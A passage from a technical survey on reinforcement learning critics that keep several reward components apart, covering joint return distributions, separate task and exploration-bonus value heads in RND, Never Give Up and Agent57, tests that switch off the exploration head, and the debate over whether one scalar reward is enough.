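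### What the joint distribution costs

With several components, C51's fixed returns become a grid. Two components need 51² = 2,601 outputs per action, and three need 132,651. Wiltzer and colleagues prove an error bound for such grids that depends on the number of points along each axis, so if the total number of points stays the same, the bound gets looser with each new component. For samples, they prove that the error bound of a related method grows much more slowly with the number of components.

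They gave the first practical algorithms with proofs of convergence for joint distributions, though only for critics that store them in tables. The usual proof for TD learning fails with two or more components. They repaired it by letting some of the stored probabilities become negative while keeping the total at 1. In tests with two components, the grid-based critic kept improving as they added points. The sample-based critic did well with few samples but improved little with more, probably because its samples got stuck in poor positions.

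Comparing two groups of samples can also take a lot of computation. Calculating the exact Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one group must move to match the other, takes time roughly proportional to the cube of the number of samples. *Vector-Valued Distributional Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation* (2026) calls this intractable for returns with several components and uses a kernel-based comparison instead.

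Debes and Tuytelaars (2026), in *Multivariate Distributional Reinforcement Learning Using Sliced Divergences*, reduce the problem to one dimension by projecting the samples onto random directions and comparing them along each one, which requires little more than sorting. If the components are food and water, one direction might measure their total and another their difference. They prove that the repeated updates converge for several distance measures when all components share a discount factor.

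However, some of these measures give biased results when the critic learns from one sampled next state at a time, as is usual in TD learning. The Wasserstein version had this problem and learned inaccurate distributions in the maze tests, but it still played Atari games very well. Debes and Tuytelaars suggest that good play may depend mainly on accurate averages. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a critic has learned the right joint distribution.

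Rare events are another difficulty. With 128 equally weighted samples, each represents 0.78% of the probability, so the critic either misses a disaster with a 0.5% chance or overstates its probability. *Stein Variational Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Haußmann and Kandemir, 2026) proves that no training method can remove this limit. The paper's critic also learns how probability density changes across the possible returns, which lets it generate as many new samples as needed. It estimated rare events more accurately than other critics with the same number of stored samples and earned similar scores on simulated robot tasks. But it has trouble with returns that take only a few exact values, such as 0 or 10 of food, and falls back on the stored samples in those cases.

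## Separate value heads for task reward and exploration bonuses

When task rewards are rare, an agent that moves at random may never find one. Designers therefore often have the agent give itself a bonus, called the intrinsic reward, for reaching unfamiliar states. The reward from the task is called the extrinsic reward. A critic can treat the two rewards as separate components, and nobody has to label them because the agent computes the bonus itself.

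A simple exploration bonus is 1/√n on the nth visit to a state. This doesn't work when the agent sees images, because almost no image occurs twice. The agent instead needs a way to measure how unfamiliar an image is.

### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, measured this with two neural networks. The target network f has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation into a list of numbers. The predictor network f̂ learns to produce the same list from the observations the agent has collected. The bonus for reaching s′ is the predictor's squared error:

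i = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖²

The error is small for observations similar to many earlier ones and larger for unfamiliar ones. This method is random network distillation (RND).

An older bonus rewards errors in predicting the next observation, so an agent can earn it forever by watching something random, such as television static. RND avoids this problem because its target network always gives the same output for the same observation. Burda and colleagues compared the two bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with deadly obstacles and rewards hundreds of steps apart. The agent with the older bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because random repeats of its actions made each crossing unpredictable. It scored 400, compared with 8,152 for RND.

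A high bonus doesn't always mean there is something to learn. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) finds that, with a bonus for surprising observations, the best policy keeps a random display switched on even when the agent already knows the display's probabilities.

### Two heads with different rules

Burda and colleagues could have added the bonus to the task reward and trained an ordinary critic on the total. Instead, they gave PPO's critic two heads:

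V(s) = V_E(s) + V_I(s)

V_E learns only from the task reward and V_I only from the bonus. The actor trains on the sum of the two advantages, with the task reward weighted twice as heavily as the bonus.

One reason to use separate value heads is that the two returns can end at different times. Suppose every step in the corridor earns a bonus of 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent restarts in A after reaching F.

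| State | Bonus value if the return ends in F | Bonus value if the return continues |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.71 | 10 |
| K | 1.9 | 10 |
| D | 1 | 10 |

If the exploration return ends with the episode, D looks like a poor place to explore because the episode is almost over. Burda and colleagues argue that this would make an agent too cautious in a game, where a risky jump might lead to a secret room. If the agent loses, it only has to spend time replaying familiar parts. The task return should still end with the episode, because otherwise the agent could collect an early reward, lose on purpose and repeat this forever.

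A single head can't follow both rules. On entering F, the task target is 10 and the bonus target is 1 + 0.9 × V_I(A). A single head would estimate only the combined value of A, 6.3 + 10 = 16.3, so it couldn't bootstrap from the bonus part alone.

The heads can also use different discount factors. A reward 300 steps away keeps 74% of its value at a discount factor of 0.999 but only 5% at 0.99. The task head needs the higher factor because its rewards are far apart, while the bonus arrives on every step.

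Finally, the bonus shrinks as the predictor learns, while the task reward function stays the same. Burda and colleagues therefore expected separate training signals to help the critic, even if both returns ended at the same time and had the same discount.

### The ablation that went against expectation

In a test on Montezuma's Revenge, where both returns ended with the episode and had a discount factor of 0.99, one value head did slightly better than two. Separating the heads therefore didn't improve learning by itself. Its benefit in these experiments came from allowing the two returns to have different endings or discount factors.

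The agent explored more rooms when the bonus return continued across episodes, but its average score was similar. Raising the task discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved performance. Raising the bonus discount factor to 0.999 as well made performance worse, although agents trained on the bonus alone had explored more rooms with the higher discount factor.

The size of these discount effects is uncertain. When the researchers reran their best setting with ten new random seeds, the results differed widely from those of the original five. The researchers suggest that a few early choices, such as going left or right from the first room, largely determine the score, and that changes to their code may also have contributed to the difference.

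The first level has 24 rooms. Agents trained only on the bonus consistently found more than half of them, and the best agent trained on both rewards often found 22. One run visited all 24 and completed the level once. RND's average score was well above the averages for humans (4,753) and for PPO without a bonus (2,497).

The task head also helped the researchers interpret the agent's behaviour. Once the agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, according to V_E, it often began jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Since little task value was left, the exploration bonus was a plausible reason for the jumping. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous situations stayed novel because the agent rarely managed to reach them.

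The agent clips task rewards, as C51 does, and divides the bonus by a running measure of the variation in bonus returns. As a result, neither head's values are in game points, and the unit of V_I changes during training.

### A family of policies in Never Give Up

RND's bonus eventually disappears from familiar states, even if they lead to places the agent hasn't explored. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann et al., 2020) introduced a bonus based on how much each state differs from those already visited in the current episode, so familiar states earn the bonus again in each new episode. An RND term multiplies this bonus by up to five for states that are also unfamiliar across episodes.

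The comparison ignores changes the agent can't influence because it measures similarity using features from a network that learns to infer the agent's action from two consecutive observations. In a maze whose walls changed colour at random on every step, the agent still explored systematically. An RND agent avoided the walls but didn't explore, because the changing colours made every step look new.

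Since this bonus never disappears, the resulting exploration "cannot be easily turned off". Never Give Up therefore learns 32 policies at once, each with its own weight β on the bonus:

r = r_E + βr_I

The exploration weight β ranges from 0, which ignores the bonus, to 0.3. A single network takes β as an input, much as a universal value function approximator (UVFA) takes a goal. The discount factor is 0.997 for β = 0 and falls to 0.99 for the most exploratory policy.

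In Pong, an agent with only one exploratory policy scored −9.4, while the agent with 32 policies scored 19.6 when it played with β = 0, which ignores the exploration bonus. The 32-policy agent also averaged 8,400 in Pitfall!, where earlier agents without demonstrations or hand-made features had never scored above zero. In Montezuma's Revenge, however, the most exploratory policy scored higher than the one with β = 0, so ignoring the bonus doesn't always produce the best task score.

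The network returns only the value of the mixed reward. Suppose K also has a door to a side room. Entering the room ends the episode and gives a bonus of 10 but no task reward. The other cells are familiar and give no bonus, and the discount factor is 0.9 for every β.

| β | Choice in K | Task value of A | Bonus value of A | Mixed value of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | go on to the food | 6.3 | 0 | 6.3 |
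| 0.5 | go on to the food | 6.3 | 0 | 6.3 |
| 1 | enter the side room | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Never Give Up learns only the values in the last column. Subtracting its value at β = 0 from its value at β = 1 gives 2.7, although the bonus is worth 9, because the agent loses 6.3 of task value by choosing the side room.

### Agent57 and the policy both values share

Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, split the mixed value between two networks with the same architecture:

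Q(s, a) = Q_E(s, a) + βQ_I(s, a)

Both networks train on the same experience, one with the task reward and the other with the bonus. They also share a target policy, which always takes the action with the highest Q_E + βQ_I. The paper proves that this reaches the optimum for the mixed reward. Each round k has three steps:

1. Choose the policy π that takes the action with the highest Q_E,k + βQ_I,k in every state.
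2. Update both values under π. If P averages over the next state and π's action there, the new values are Q_E,k+1 = r_E + γPQ_E,k and Q_I,k+1 = r_I + γPQ_I,k.
3. Multiply the second value by β and add it to the first. The sum is (r_E + βr_I) + γP(Q_E,k + βQ_I,k).

The last expression is the ordinary update for the mixed reward under the policy that is greedy for the current sum. Repeating this update is value iteration, which converges to the optimal values from any starting point.

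This is drQ's rule with two components and a weight on one of them, so it avoids HRA's double counting.

The proof assumes exact updates and one discount factor for both values. With separate discounts, step 3 would add γ_E PQ_E,k + γ_I βPQ_I,k to the rewards, which can't be computed from the sum Q_E,k + βQ_I,k alone. RND can use different discounts because PPO's critic only evaluates the actor's current policy, and each head can do that with its own discount factor.

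### What separate networks changed

If the optimum is the same, separate networks can help only by making that optimum easier to learn. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested this in an empty 15 × 15 room where reaching a coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The best task policy goes straight to the coin, while a strongly exploratory one avoids it and visits the rest of the room. As the largest bonus weight increased, the single network had increasing trouble learning to reach the coin with β = 0. Separate networks were much less sensitive to the weight.

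Agent57 also chooses β and the discount factor adaptively. A selection algorithm picks a pair for each episode, favouring pairs that have recently produced high task scores. The following ablation scores come from agents that added one or both of these changes to Never Give Up:

| Game | Separate networks only | Adaptive choice only | Both | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surround | 9.77 | −7.57 | 9.60 | 6.50 |
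| Pitfall! | 15,195 | 2,980 | 16,403 | 6,464 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 11,540 | 7,620 | 7,967 | 4,753 |
| Skiing | −19,818 | −4,052 | −4,279 | −4,337 |

Surround resembles the coin room because trapping the opponent earns a point but sends the player back to the start. Separate networks brought the score close to the maximum of 10. In Skiing, the adaptive choice raised the score by allowing a very high discount factor. The scores in Pitfall! and Montezuma's Revenge varied widely between runs.

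Removing the separate networks from Agent57 lowered its average score on ten difficult games by more than 20%, with each game's score capped at the human level. The full agent, which also used longer training sequences, was the first to beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games, but it needed 78 billion frames to beat the benchmark in Skiing.

### Task value under an exploring policy

The split shows how much of a value comes from the task and how much from the bonus, but both parts are estimated for a policy that pursues the two together. In the corridor with the side room, the task value of A is 0 at β = 1, even though an agent that ignored the bonus could get 6.3. If the bonus then shrank from 10 to below 7, the agent would choose the food again and the task value of A would jump to 6.3 without any change in the task.

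Comparing the actions in K shows the reason for the choice more clearly. At β = 1, going on has a task value of 7 and a bonus value of 0, while the side room has a task value of 0 and a bonus value of 10, so the agent chooses the side room because of the bonus.

Agent57 also learns values for β = 0, which give the expected task reward for a policy that ignores the bonus. RND trains only the exploring policy, so V_E always estimates the task reward under that policy. A later section covers what happens when a developer removes the bonus head after training.

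### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use separate estimates. *Adventurer* (2025) learns one advantage function for the task and another for novelty, for much the same reasons as Burda and colleagues. In *TABX*, Lee, Oh and Lee (2026) add RND to a multi-agent version of PPO, compute an advantage for each of the two rewards, and sum them. In one simulated battle with rare rewards, the bonus helped the agents start winning after about 15 million steps. In another, agents without the bonus reached similar win rates after about 20 million steps when they acted more randomly. These tests measure the effect of the bonus and don't show whether computing the advantages separately helps.

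Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, deliberately estimate task value under exploring policies. Their method makes several copies of a base policy and trains each on a different intrinsic reward, with its own intrinsic critic. A second critic for each copy estimates how much task reward that copy earns. The method uses these estimates to update the base policy so that copies trained from it would earn more task reward, giving the most weight to the copies that already earn the most. It outperformed the methods they compared it with, but using more intrinsic rewards requires more data.

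Other systems don't separate the values. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) adds the RND bonus to the team's reward and trains its value function on the total. In language-model training, *CDE* (2025) uses disagreement among a critic's several heads as the exploration bonus, but the heads don't represent different rewards. The bonus shrinks as similar responses become more common in training.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides a language model's rewards into extrinsic and intrinsic ones. It discounts the extrinsic reward for a correct answer but not the intrinsic rewards for correct formatting.

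## Switching off the exploration head at test time

A trained agent may keep doing things that earned it exploration bonuses during training, such as jumping over the skull in Montezuma's Revenge. If the critic keeps task reward and bonus in separate heads, an engineer can test whether the bonus estimate still causes this behaviour by freezing the network, setting the bonus head's weight in action selection to zero and letting the agent act. Any exploratory behaviour that remains must have another cause.

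Szita and Lőrincz (2008) described such a switch in *The many faces of optimism*. Their agent picks the action with the highest sum of task value and κ times exploration value, so setting κ to 0 stops the exploration immediately. Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, contrast this with an agent that adds the exploration bonus to the reward and learns a single value. Changing the bonus's weight in that agent affects only future rewards, and the old bonuses stay in the value.

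### When the choice flips and when it doesn't

With the bonus head on, the agent takes the action with the highest Q_E + βQ_I, as Agent57 does. With the head off, it takes the action with the highest Q_E. In a state with two actions, the choice flips from a₁ to a₂ if

β[Q_I(s, a₁) − Q_I(s, a₂)] > Q_E(s, a₂) − Q_E(s, a₁) > 0

As with the shaping head, only differences between actions count.

In the earlier version of the corridor with the side room off K, the room is unfamiliar and offers a bonus of 10 and no task reward. In a new version, the agent knows the room well and the bonus is only 2, but on half of all walks the room holds a prize of +20 that the agent can't see from K. In both versions, β is 1.

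| Side room | Action in K | Task value | Bonus value | Head on | Head off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, no prize | go on | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Unfamiliar, no prize | enter the room | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Familiar, prize on half of walks | go on | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Familiar, prize on half of walks | enter the room | 10 | 2 | 12 | 10 |

Removing the exploration head sends the agent to the food if the room never holds a prize. If it sometimes does, the agent keeps looking into the room, because the task head has learned that looking is worth 10 on average. This is still exploration in the everyday sense, since the agent finds out each time whether the prize is there. The agent may well have first entered the room for the bonus and only then discovered the prize, so the test shows what drives the choice now but not how the agent came to make it.

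### Which agents have a switch

The test suits agents that choose actions by adding Q-heads. Agent57 is one, but both of its networks also take the identity of the policy as an input, so the bonus can be removed in two ways. The first is to select the policy that Agent57 learned for β = 0, which brings in a different set of task values. The second, which is the test described here, is to keep the exploring policy as the input and drop only the bonus term. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues used the first when they compared exploring and task-only behaviour in the coin room.

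Never Give Up has no separate bonus head to remove. Its network receives the latest bonus as an input, which Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues added because the bonus can change in ways that the state and action don't predict. An agent with both a bonus head and this input could keep reacting to novelty after the head was switched off, so a proper test would have to hold the input constant too.

In an actor-critic method such as PPO, switching off the exploration head at test time doesn't change the agent's behavior, because the critic isn't used to choose actions and the learned behavior is stored in the actor's weights. This applies to the skull-jumping agent of Burda and colleagues. A developer could continue training the actor on the task advantage alone and see whether the jumping fades. But this changes the agent during the measurement, and it may not work, because the task advantage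 won't discourage jumping if jumping doesn't reduce task reward.

### What can mislead the test

The task head usually estimates task reward under the exploring policy. Szita and Lőrincz, for example, update both values using the action with the highest combined value. Adding an exit from A that gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode to the earlier version without the prize shows the effect.

| Agent | Value of the exit | Value of stepping right | Choice in A |
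|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus head on | 1 | 0 + 9 = 9 | right |
| Bonus head off | 1 | 0 | exit |
| Trained without the bonus | 1 | 6.3 | right |

With the exploration head off, the agent leaves with a reward of 1. If it had stepped right, it would have gone on from K to the food, because the bonus no longer draws it into the side room. The agent chooses poorly because the task head's estimate for stepping right is still based on the bonus drawing it into that room, where there is no task reward.

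One remedy is to bootstrap the task head from its own maximum at the next state, as in HRA, which gives stepping right a value of 6.3. Separate maxima mislead an agent that adds its heads together, but with the bonus head off, this agent uses only the task head. It still needs enough walks to the food in its training data to learn this value.

Shared layers cause a different problem, because the bonus can shape the features that the task head uses. In *When Should Agents Explore?*, Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021) trained agents on seven Atari games, some with an extra head for intrinsic value. Even agents that never acted on this head learned at a different rate from agents without it, which Pîslar and colleagues attribute to the extra training task. In Never Give Up, sharing layers may have lowered scores. Playing with β = 0, it averaged 533 in Breakout and 68,700 in Beam Rider,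 while its base agent scored 838 and 111,100 without any bonus. Its developers suspected that features learned for the bonus interfered slightly with the task policy, which zeroing a head at test time can't undo.

Switching off the head may also send the agent into unfamiliar states. In the version without the prize, the exploring agent stops visiting D once it prefers the side room, so its estimates there may be old or wrong. The engineer could then take a mistaken action in D for exploration. Random moves are easier to deal with because the engineer can set their rate to the same value, ideally zero, with the head on and off.

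Sometimes the test has nothing to detect. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction* includes a task in which an agent must reproduce a dictated sequence of tokens.

The 2026 paper proves that the best policies with and without the bonus are the same when every correct token earns a reward, because getting more tokens right never lowers the bonus. If the reward comes only at the end, the proof needs a high enough discount factor, which for ten tokens means above 0.9. Agent57's coin room would be similar if taking the coin didn't end the episode, since policies with and without the bonus could both start by collecting it. In such tasks, behavior would be expected to stay the same after the exploration head is switched off, so the lack of change would not be evidence of a habit.

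### A design with controls

A full version of the test needs more than a comparison of the agent with the head on and off.

| Agent | What the comparison checks |
|---|---|
| Bonus head on | what the agent normally does |
| Bonus head set to zero | whether the bonus estimate drives the behaviour |
| Bonus head replaced by noise | whether any disturbance of the same size would have this effect |
| Retrained without the bonus | whether the task alone produces the behaviour |
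| Retrained with the bonus | whether retraining itself changes the behaviour |

For the noise control, the engineer can shuffle the bonus head's outputs among states, which keeps their sizes but breaks their link to novelty. If zeroing the head and shuffling its outputs both stop the skull-jumping, the habit may just be fragile.

The retrained agents should learn from the data that the original agent collected, because an agent that starts from scratch without a bonus may never find the reward, and would then differ from the original in skill as well as in exploration. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a language-model agent that mixes paints in a simulated laboratory. Without its intrinsic reward, the agent stopped improving at a lower level. When the intrinsic reward was halved, doubled or replaced with RND, the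 agent's final performance was similar to the original's.

A behaviour may persist after the exploration head is zeroed. If an agent retrained without the bonus also shows it, the task probably rewards it, as with the hidden prize. If the retrained agent doesn't show it, the likely explanations are that the task head estimates returns under the exploring policy, that the bonus shaped the features, or that the estimates are wrong in unfamiliar states.

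The engineer also has to decide what counts as exploratory, and the amount of bonus an agent collects isn't a reliable measure. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* gives an example in which the agent starts by choosing either to keep a random display running or to find out whether an alarm will ever ring. Several common bonuses favour the display. If switching off the head made an agent check the alarm instead, it would collect less bonus but explore more. Under the paper's criterion, one policy explores at least as well as another if its records are enough to simulate what the other would have observed, whichever possible world is the real one.

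### The closest evidence

No published study appears to have run the full test. Morere and Ramos came closest, but their agents store values in tables and so have no shared layers. In Cliff Walking, a grid with a goal and a cliff edge, they set the exploration weight to zero after 30 episodes and stopped all learning. Over 100 runs, the agent with separate values kept performing well, while the returns of an agent with one mixed value collapsed. In another experiment, they switched exploration back on, and both agents continued to improve at a similar rate.

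They also tried a taxi task, stopping exploration once the agent had reached a target return in five consecutive test episodes.

| Agent in the taxi task | Episodes to reach the target | Average return afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Separate values | 111 | 0.08 |
| One mixed value | 242 | −33.26 |

Each wrong pick-up or drop-off lowers the return by 0.1, so a return of −33.26 takes more than 300 mistakes. The agent probably got stuck in a loop. The bonus was a penalty of 1 each time the agent repeated an action in a state, so during learning the penalties would eventually push it out of a loop. Once learning stops, the agent can repeat the loop indefinitely.

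These results show that separate task values can be good enough to act on alone. However, Morere and Ramos measured only returns, so we don't know whether the agents still made exploratory detours. The experiments had no noise control, and the agent without a bonus never reached the target in the taxi task, so we can learn little from it about which habits remain after training with a bonus.

Never Give Up compares policies with β = 0 and β = 0.3 across games, although it switches between them by changing the policy input instead of zeroing a head. The two policies scored about the same in Q\*bert and many other games but behaved very differently in Pitfall! and Beam Rider. A switch-off test would therefore be more informative in those two games.

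Other studies remove the bonus by training a second policy. In *Offline Retraining for Online RL*, Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023) let one agent explore with an RND bonus, then train another from scratch on the same data using only the task reward. In their simplest example, an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal, and the demonstrations show only the longer way. A large bonus led the first agent to discover the shorter way, but the agent kept exploring instead of trying to reach the goal. The second agent learned the shorter way from the first one's data.

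In two simulated walking and running tasks, the exploring agents reached the goal 27.5% of the time on average and the retrained ones 73%. Part of this gain may come from extra training on successful steps. Mark and colleagues isolated the effect of the bonus better in a separate control, where they retrained agents on the same data but left the bonus in, frozen at its current level. These agents did substantially worse than those retrained without the bonus, so the benefit didn't come from a fresh start alone.

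*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends bonuses that fade to zero once the agent understands its surroundings, since a lasting bonus can bias the final policy. In practice the bonus may not fade. When Mark and colleagues tracked RND's bonus in two tasks, it stayed above zero in both and rose over time in one. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, found that the bonus's effect on the score depends on the game. RND's bonus is very helpful in Montezuma's Revenge, but it made PPO much worse in James Bond.

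Training a second policy is difficult in its own way, because it learns from states that another policy chose to visit. When Mark and colleagues retrained with TD3, a standard algorithm, the value estimates exploded and the agent failed. They needed a pessimistic method, which avoids relying on actions that the data don't cover. In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021) trained both policies at the same time and saw unstable results in several tasks, which they attribute to the two policies drifting apart. Penalising the difference between the policies made training steadier, but it also ties the task policy to the exploring one, so the task policy is a less independent control.

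## Weighting the components and changing the weights after training

Switching off an exploration head means setting one weight to zero. An engineer could change any other weight in the same way, for instance to make food count for less in an agent's choices. The effect depends on the rule that turns the component values into a choice.

### From a list of values to a choice

Suppose the agent in K can go on to D or turn back to A. Under the policy of always stepping right, the food and shock values are (9, −2) for going on and (7.29, −1.62) for turning back.

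| Rule | Going on | Turning back | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 7 | 5.67 | go on |
| Weighted sum, shock counts five times | −1 | −0.81 | turn back |
| Threshold: shock value of at least −1.8, then most food | fails | passes | turn back |
| Priority: least shock, food only breaks ties | −2 | −1.62 | turn back |

The weighted sum gives a different answer once the shock weight passes 4.5. Only the plain sum is easier to work with among these rules, because multiplying a reward by a weight multiplies its value by the same weight. A weighted sum of component values is therefore the ordinary value of the component rewards summed with the same weights.

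But a weighted sum cannot make some reasonable choices. Suppose three paths give (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) of food and water. If the weights add up to 1, the third path always scores 4 and the better of the other two scores at least 5, so no positive weights select the balanced path. An agent that needs both food and water would want that path, and a rule that maximises the smaller of the two amounts selects it.

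### Ghosts and the last pellets

HRA had a different problem with plain sums in Ms. Pac-Man. Van Seijen and colleagues multiplied each prediction of reaching a pellet by 10 and each prediction of meeting a ghost by −1,000. The agent quickly reached about 10,000 points and then got worse. It had trouble finishing levels because the ghost values outweighed those of the few pellets left.

Suppose one pellet remains. The pellet prediction is 0.3 for going left and 0.2 for going right, and the ghost prediction is 0.012 for going left and 0.010 for going right.

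| Rule | Left | Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 3 − 12 = −9 | 2 − 10 = −8 | right, away from the pellet |
| Normalised sum | 1 − 0.12 = 0.88 | 0.67 − 0.10 = 0.57 | left, towards the pellet |

The second row divides both pellet scores by the larger one and lowers the ghost multiplier to −10. Van Seijen and colleagues made the same kind of change, rescaling the summed scores to between 0 and 1 and using −10 for ghosts. Their agent's scores then kept rising.

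Normalising also changes the trade-offs the agent makes. With 100 such pellets on the board, the scores would be 300 and 200, and the normalised row would be the same. So one pellet at the end of a level counts as much, when weighed against a ghost, as a hundred did earlier. This helps the agent finish levels, but the result is no longer the value of any fixed weighted reward.

### Why non-linear rules break the Bellman equation

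A utility function u turns a list of returns into one number. If u is a weighted sum, the utility of past and future rewards is the utility of the past plus the utility of the future. The past adds the same amount to every option, so the agent can ignore it, a property the Bellman equation relies on.

Now suppose the utility is the smaller of the agent's total food and total water, with no discounting. An agent that reaches the fork with 10 units of food should take the water path, for a utility of 10 instead of 0. If it arrives with 10 units of water, it should take the food path. The fork is the same state in both cases, so a critic whose only input is the state can't produce the right choice in both. Calculating utility from future rewards alone also fails, because each path by itself has a utility of 0.

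Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, write the general problem as

max E[u(R⁻ + R⁺)] ≠ u(R⁻) + max E[u(R⁺)]

where R⁻ is the list of rewards already collected and R⁺ the list still to come. One repair is to add the running totals to the state and pay the utility as a single reward at the end of the episode. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, point out that this makes rewards very sparse, which slows learning. With a threshold rule, the agent can't collect the reward earlier, because a total that has passed the threshold may fall below it again.

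### The utility of the average and the average utility

When outcomes are random, we also have to decide whether to average before or after applying the utility function. Hayes and colleagues show the difference with two lotteries and the utility x₁² + x₂². The first lottery pays (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal chance. The second pays (1, 3) nine times in ten and (10, 2) otherwise.

| | Average return | Utility of the average | Average utility |
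|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | (3, 3) | 18 | 19 |
| Second lottery | (1.9, 2.9) | 12.02 | 19.4 |

The first lottery is better if we average first, and the second is better if we apply the utility function first. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a power plant. If the law limits its total pollution over a year, the average pollution matters, and good days can offset bad ones. If the plant pays a fine for every day above a limit, the average utility matters.

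In an example from *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), one policy averages 1.5 per step on each of two objectives and another averages 1. The first policy has the higher average on both objectives, but its utility is zero in every episode.

A component critic stores averages, so it can supply only the utility of those averages. In the earlier example, one state gives both food and water or neither, and the other gives exactly one. If utility is the smaller of the two amounts, the utility of the averages is 5 in both states. The average utility is 5 in the first state but 0 in the second, and computing it requires the joint distribution of food and water.

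Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, add a third option, applying the utility at every step and summing the results. A critic can easily handle this by treating the utility of each step's rewards as one more reward component. They compared the three options on a simulated schedule for three workers and three toxic jobs over 30 days. When the utility was applied daily, workers mostly stayed on the jobs that matched their skills. Applying it to each month's total produced a rotation that kept everyone near the limit. Applying it to the long-run average protected two workers but not the least experienced one. They tested each option with a different learning algorithm and only three random seeds, so some of the contrast may come from the algorithms.

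### Is one number enough?

The choice of rule is part of a wider dispute. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving the maximisation of a single numerical reward. They hold that this number can represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk, and they regard methods built for several objectives as solutions to special cases. Sutton, one of the paper's four authors, said after a talk on the subject in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem", according to Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley.

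Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that the special case is the single number, since it is a list of length one. They make three further objections:

- Weighted sums miss some of the best compromises, like the balanced path above, and no single number can represent a strict priority of one objective over another.
- An agent that receives only the total learns about only one set of weights. If fuel becomes expensive, a self-driving car trained on one number has to learn again, while a car with separate values for time, comfort, safety and fuel could change its weights.
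- Unrestricted maximisation of one simple reward is dangerous, and an agent that knows only its total can't explain which trade-off it made.

A defender of scalar reward can answer part of this by pointing out that any fixed rule S for combining a list of values V produces one number, S(V), so an agent that maximises it has a single objective, however complicated. This holds for the threshold rule and the smaller-of-two rule. A strict priority is harder to express as one number, but if there are only finitely many possible outcomes, a large enough weight on the higher-priority value gives the same ranking.

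The answer doesn't support the stronger claim that a sum of rewards can express every goal. As the fork shows, S(V) may not split into one reward per step unless the state includes the running totals. The utility of an average generally can't be given as a reward at all, because no single episode reveals the average. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some environments have tasks that no reward based on the current state can express. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) sets out the conditions a goal must meet for a reward to express it, instead of declaring the hypothesis true or false. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a scalar reward therefore excludes goals whose outcomes can't be compared or measured on a common scale.

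The answer also doesn't address the second objection. Once the agent has only S(V), nobody can read off the parts or change S without retraining. Being able to do those two things is the best reason for keeping the list, and neither requires a non-linear rule.

### Byrnes's proposal

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, built a design around these two uses in 2021. He expected advanced AI systems to learn from a reward with many meaningfully different parts. He complained that an ordinary critic's values don't show why the system rates a plan highly, and that they take a long time to catch up after the reward changes. He compared this delay to a car whose wheels respond late to the steering wheel.

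His design changes only the critic:

1. The critic receives each reward component separately and learns a value for each by TD learning.
2. To compare plans, the system adds the component values, so its choices are the same as before.
3. To train the part that proposes plans, the system adds the prediction errors, so policy learning still uses one number.

If the developers later remove a component, the system leaves it out of the sum. It may still come up with plans that used to be rewarded, but it now rates them lower and rejects them. Byrnes estimated that keeping the components separate takes a few percent more computation, because having twenty value outputs instead of one enlarges only the final layer, a small part of a large network. He estimated that learning a separate policy for each component would take several times as much computation. He based both estimates on the structure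 of the networks, not on measurements.

Like the switch-off test for exploration heads, the design works only if the critic helps choose actions at run time.

### Setting food to zero in the corridor

The control claim holds up well in the basic corridor, where the agent can only step right. Setting the food weight to 0 immediately changes the value of A from 6.3 to −1.8, while an ordinary critic would need three more walks, and the agent would get a shock on each. But the parts have to be right. If the critic had wrongly split K's 7 into 12 and −5, its value for K would now be off by 3.

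Problems arise when the agent has choices, for example if it can turn back in K or leave A by an exit that gives a mild shock of −1 and ends the episode. During training, the agent always stepped right, because the food outweighed the shock. With the weight on food set to 0, only the shock values count.

| Action | Stored value | Value after learning about the new policy | Best possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
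| A: take the exit | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| A: step right | −1.8 | −0.81 | 0 |
| K: go on | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| K: turn back | −1.62 | −0.9 | 0 |

The best plan is to walk back and forth between A and K, which incurs no penalty. The reweighted agent instead takes the exit and receives a shock of −1. Its stored value for stepping right is −1.8, because that is the value for an agent that walks on through D, even though the reweighted agent would now turn back in K.

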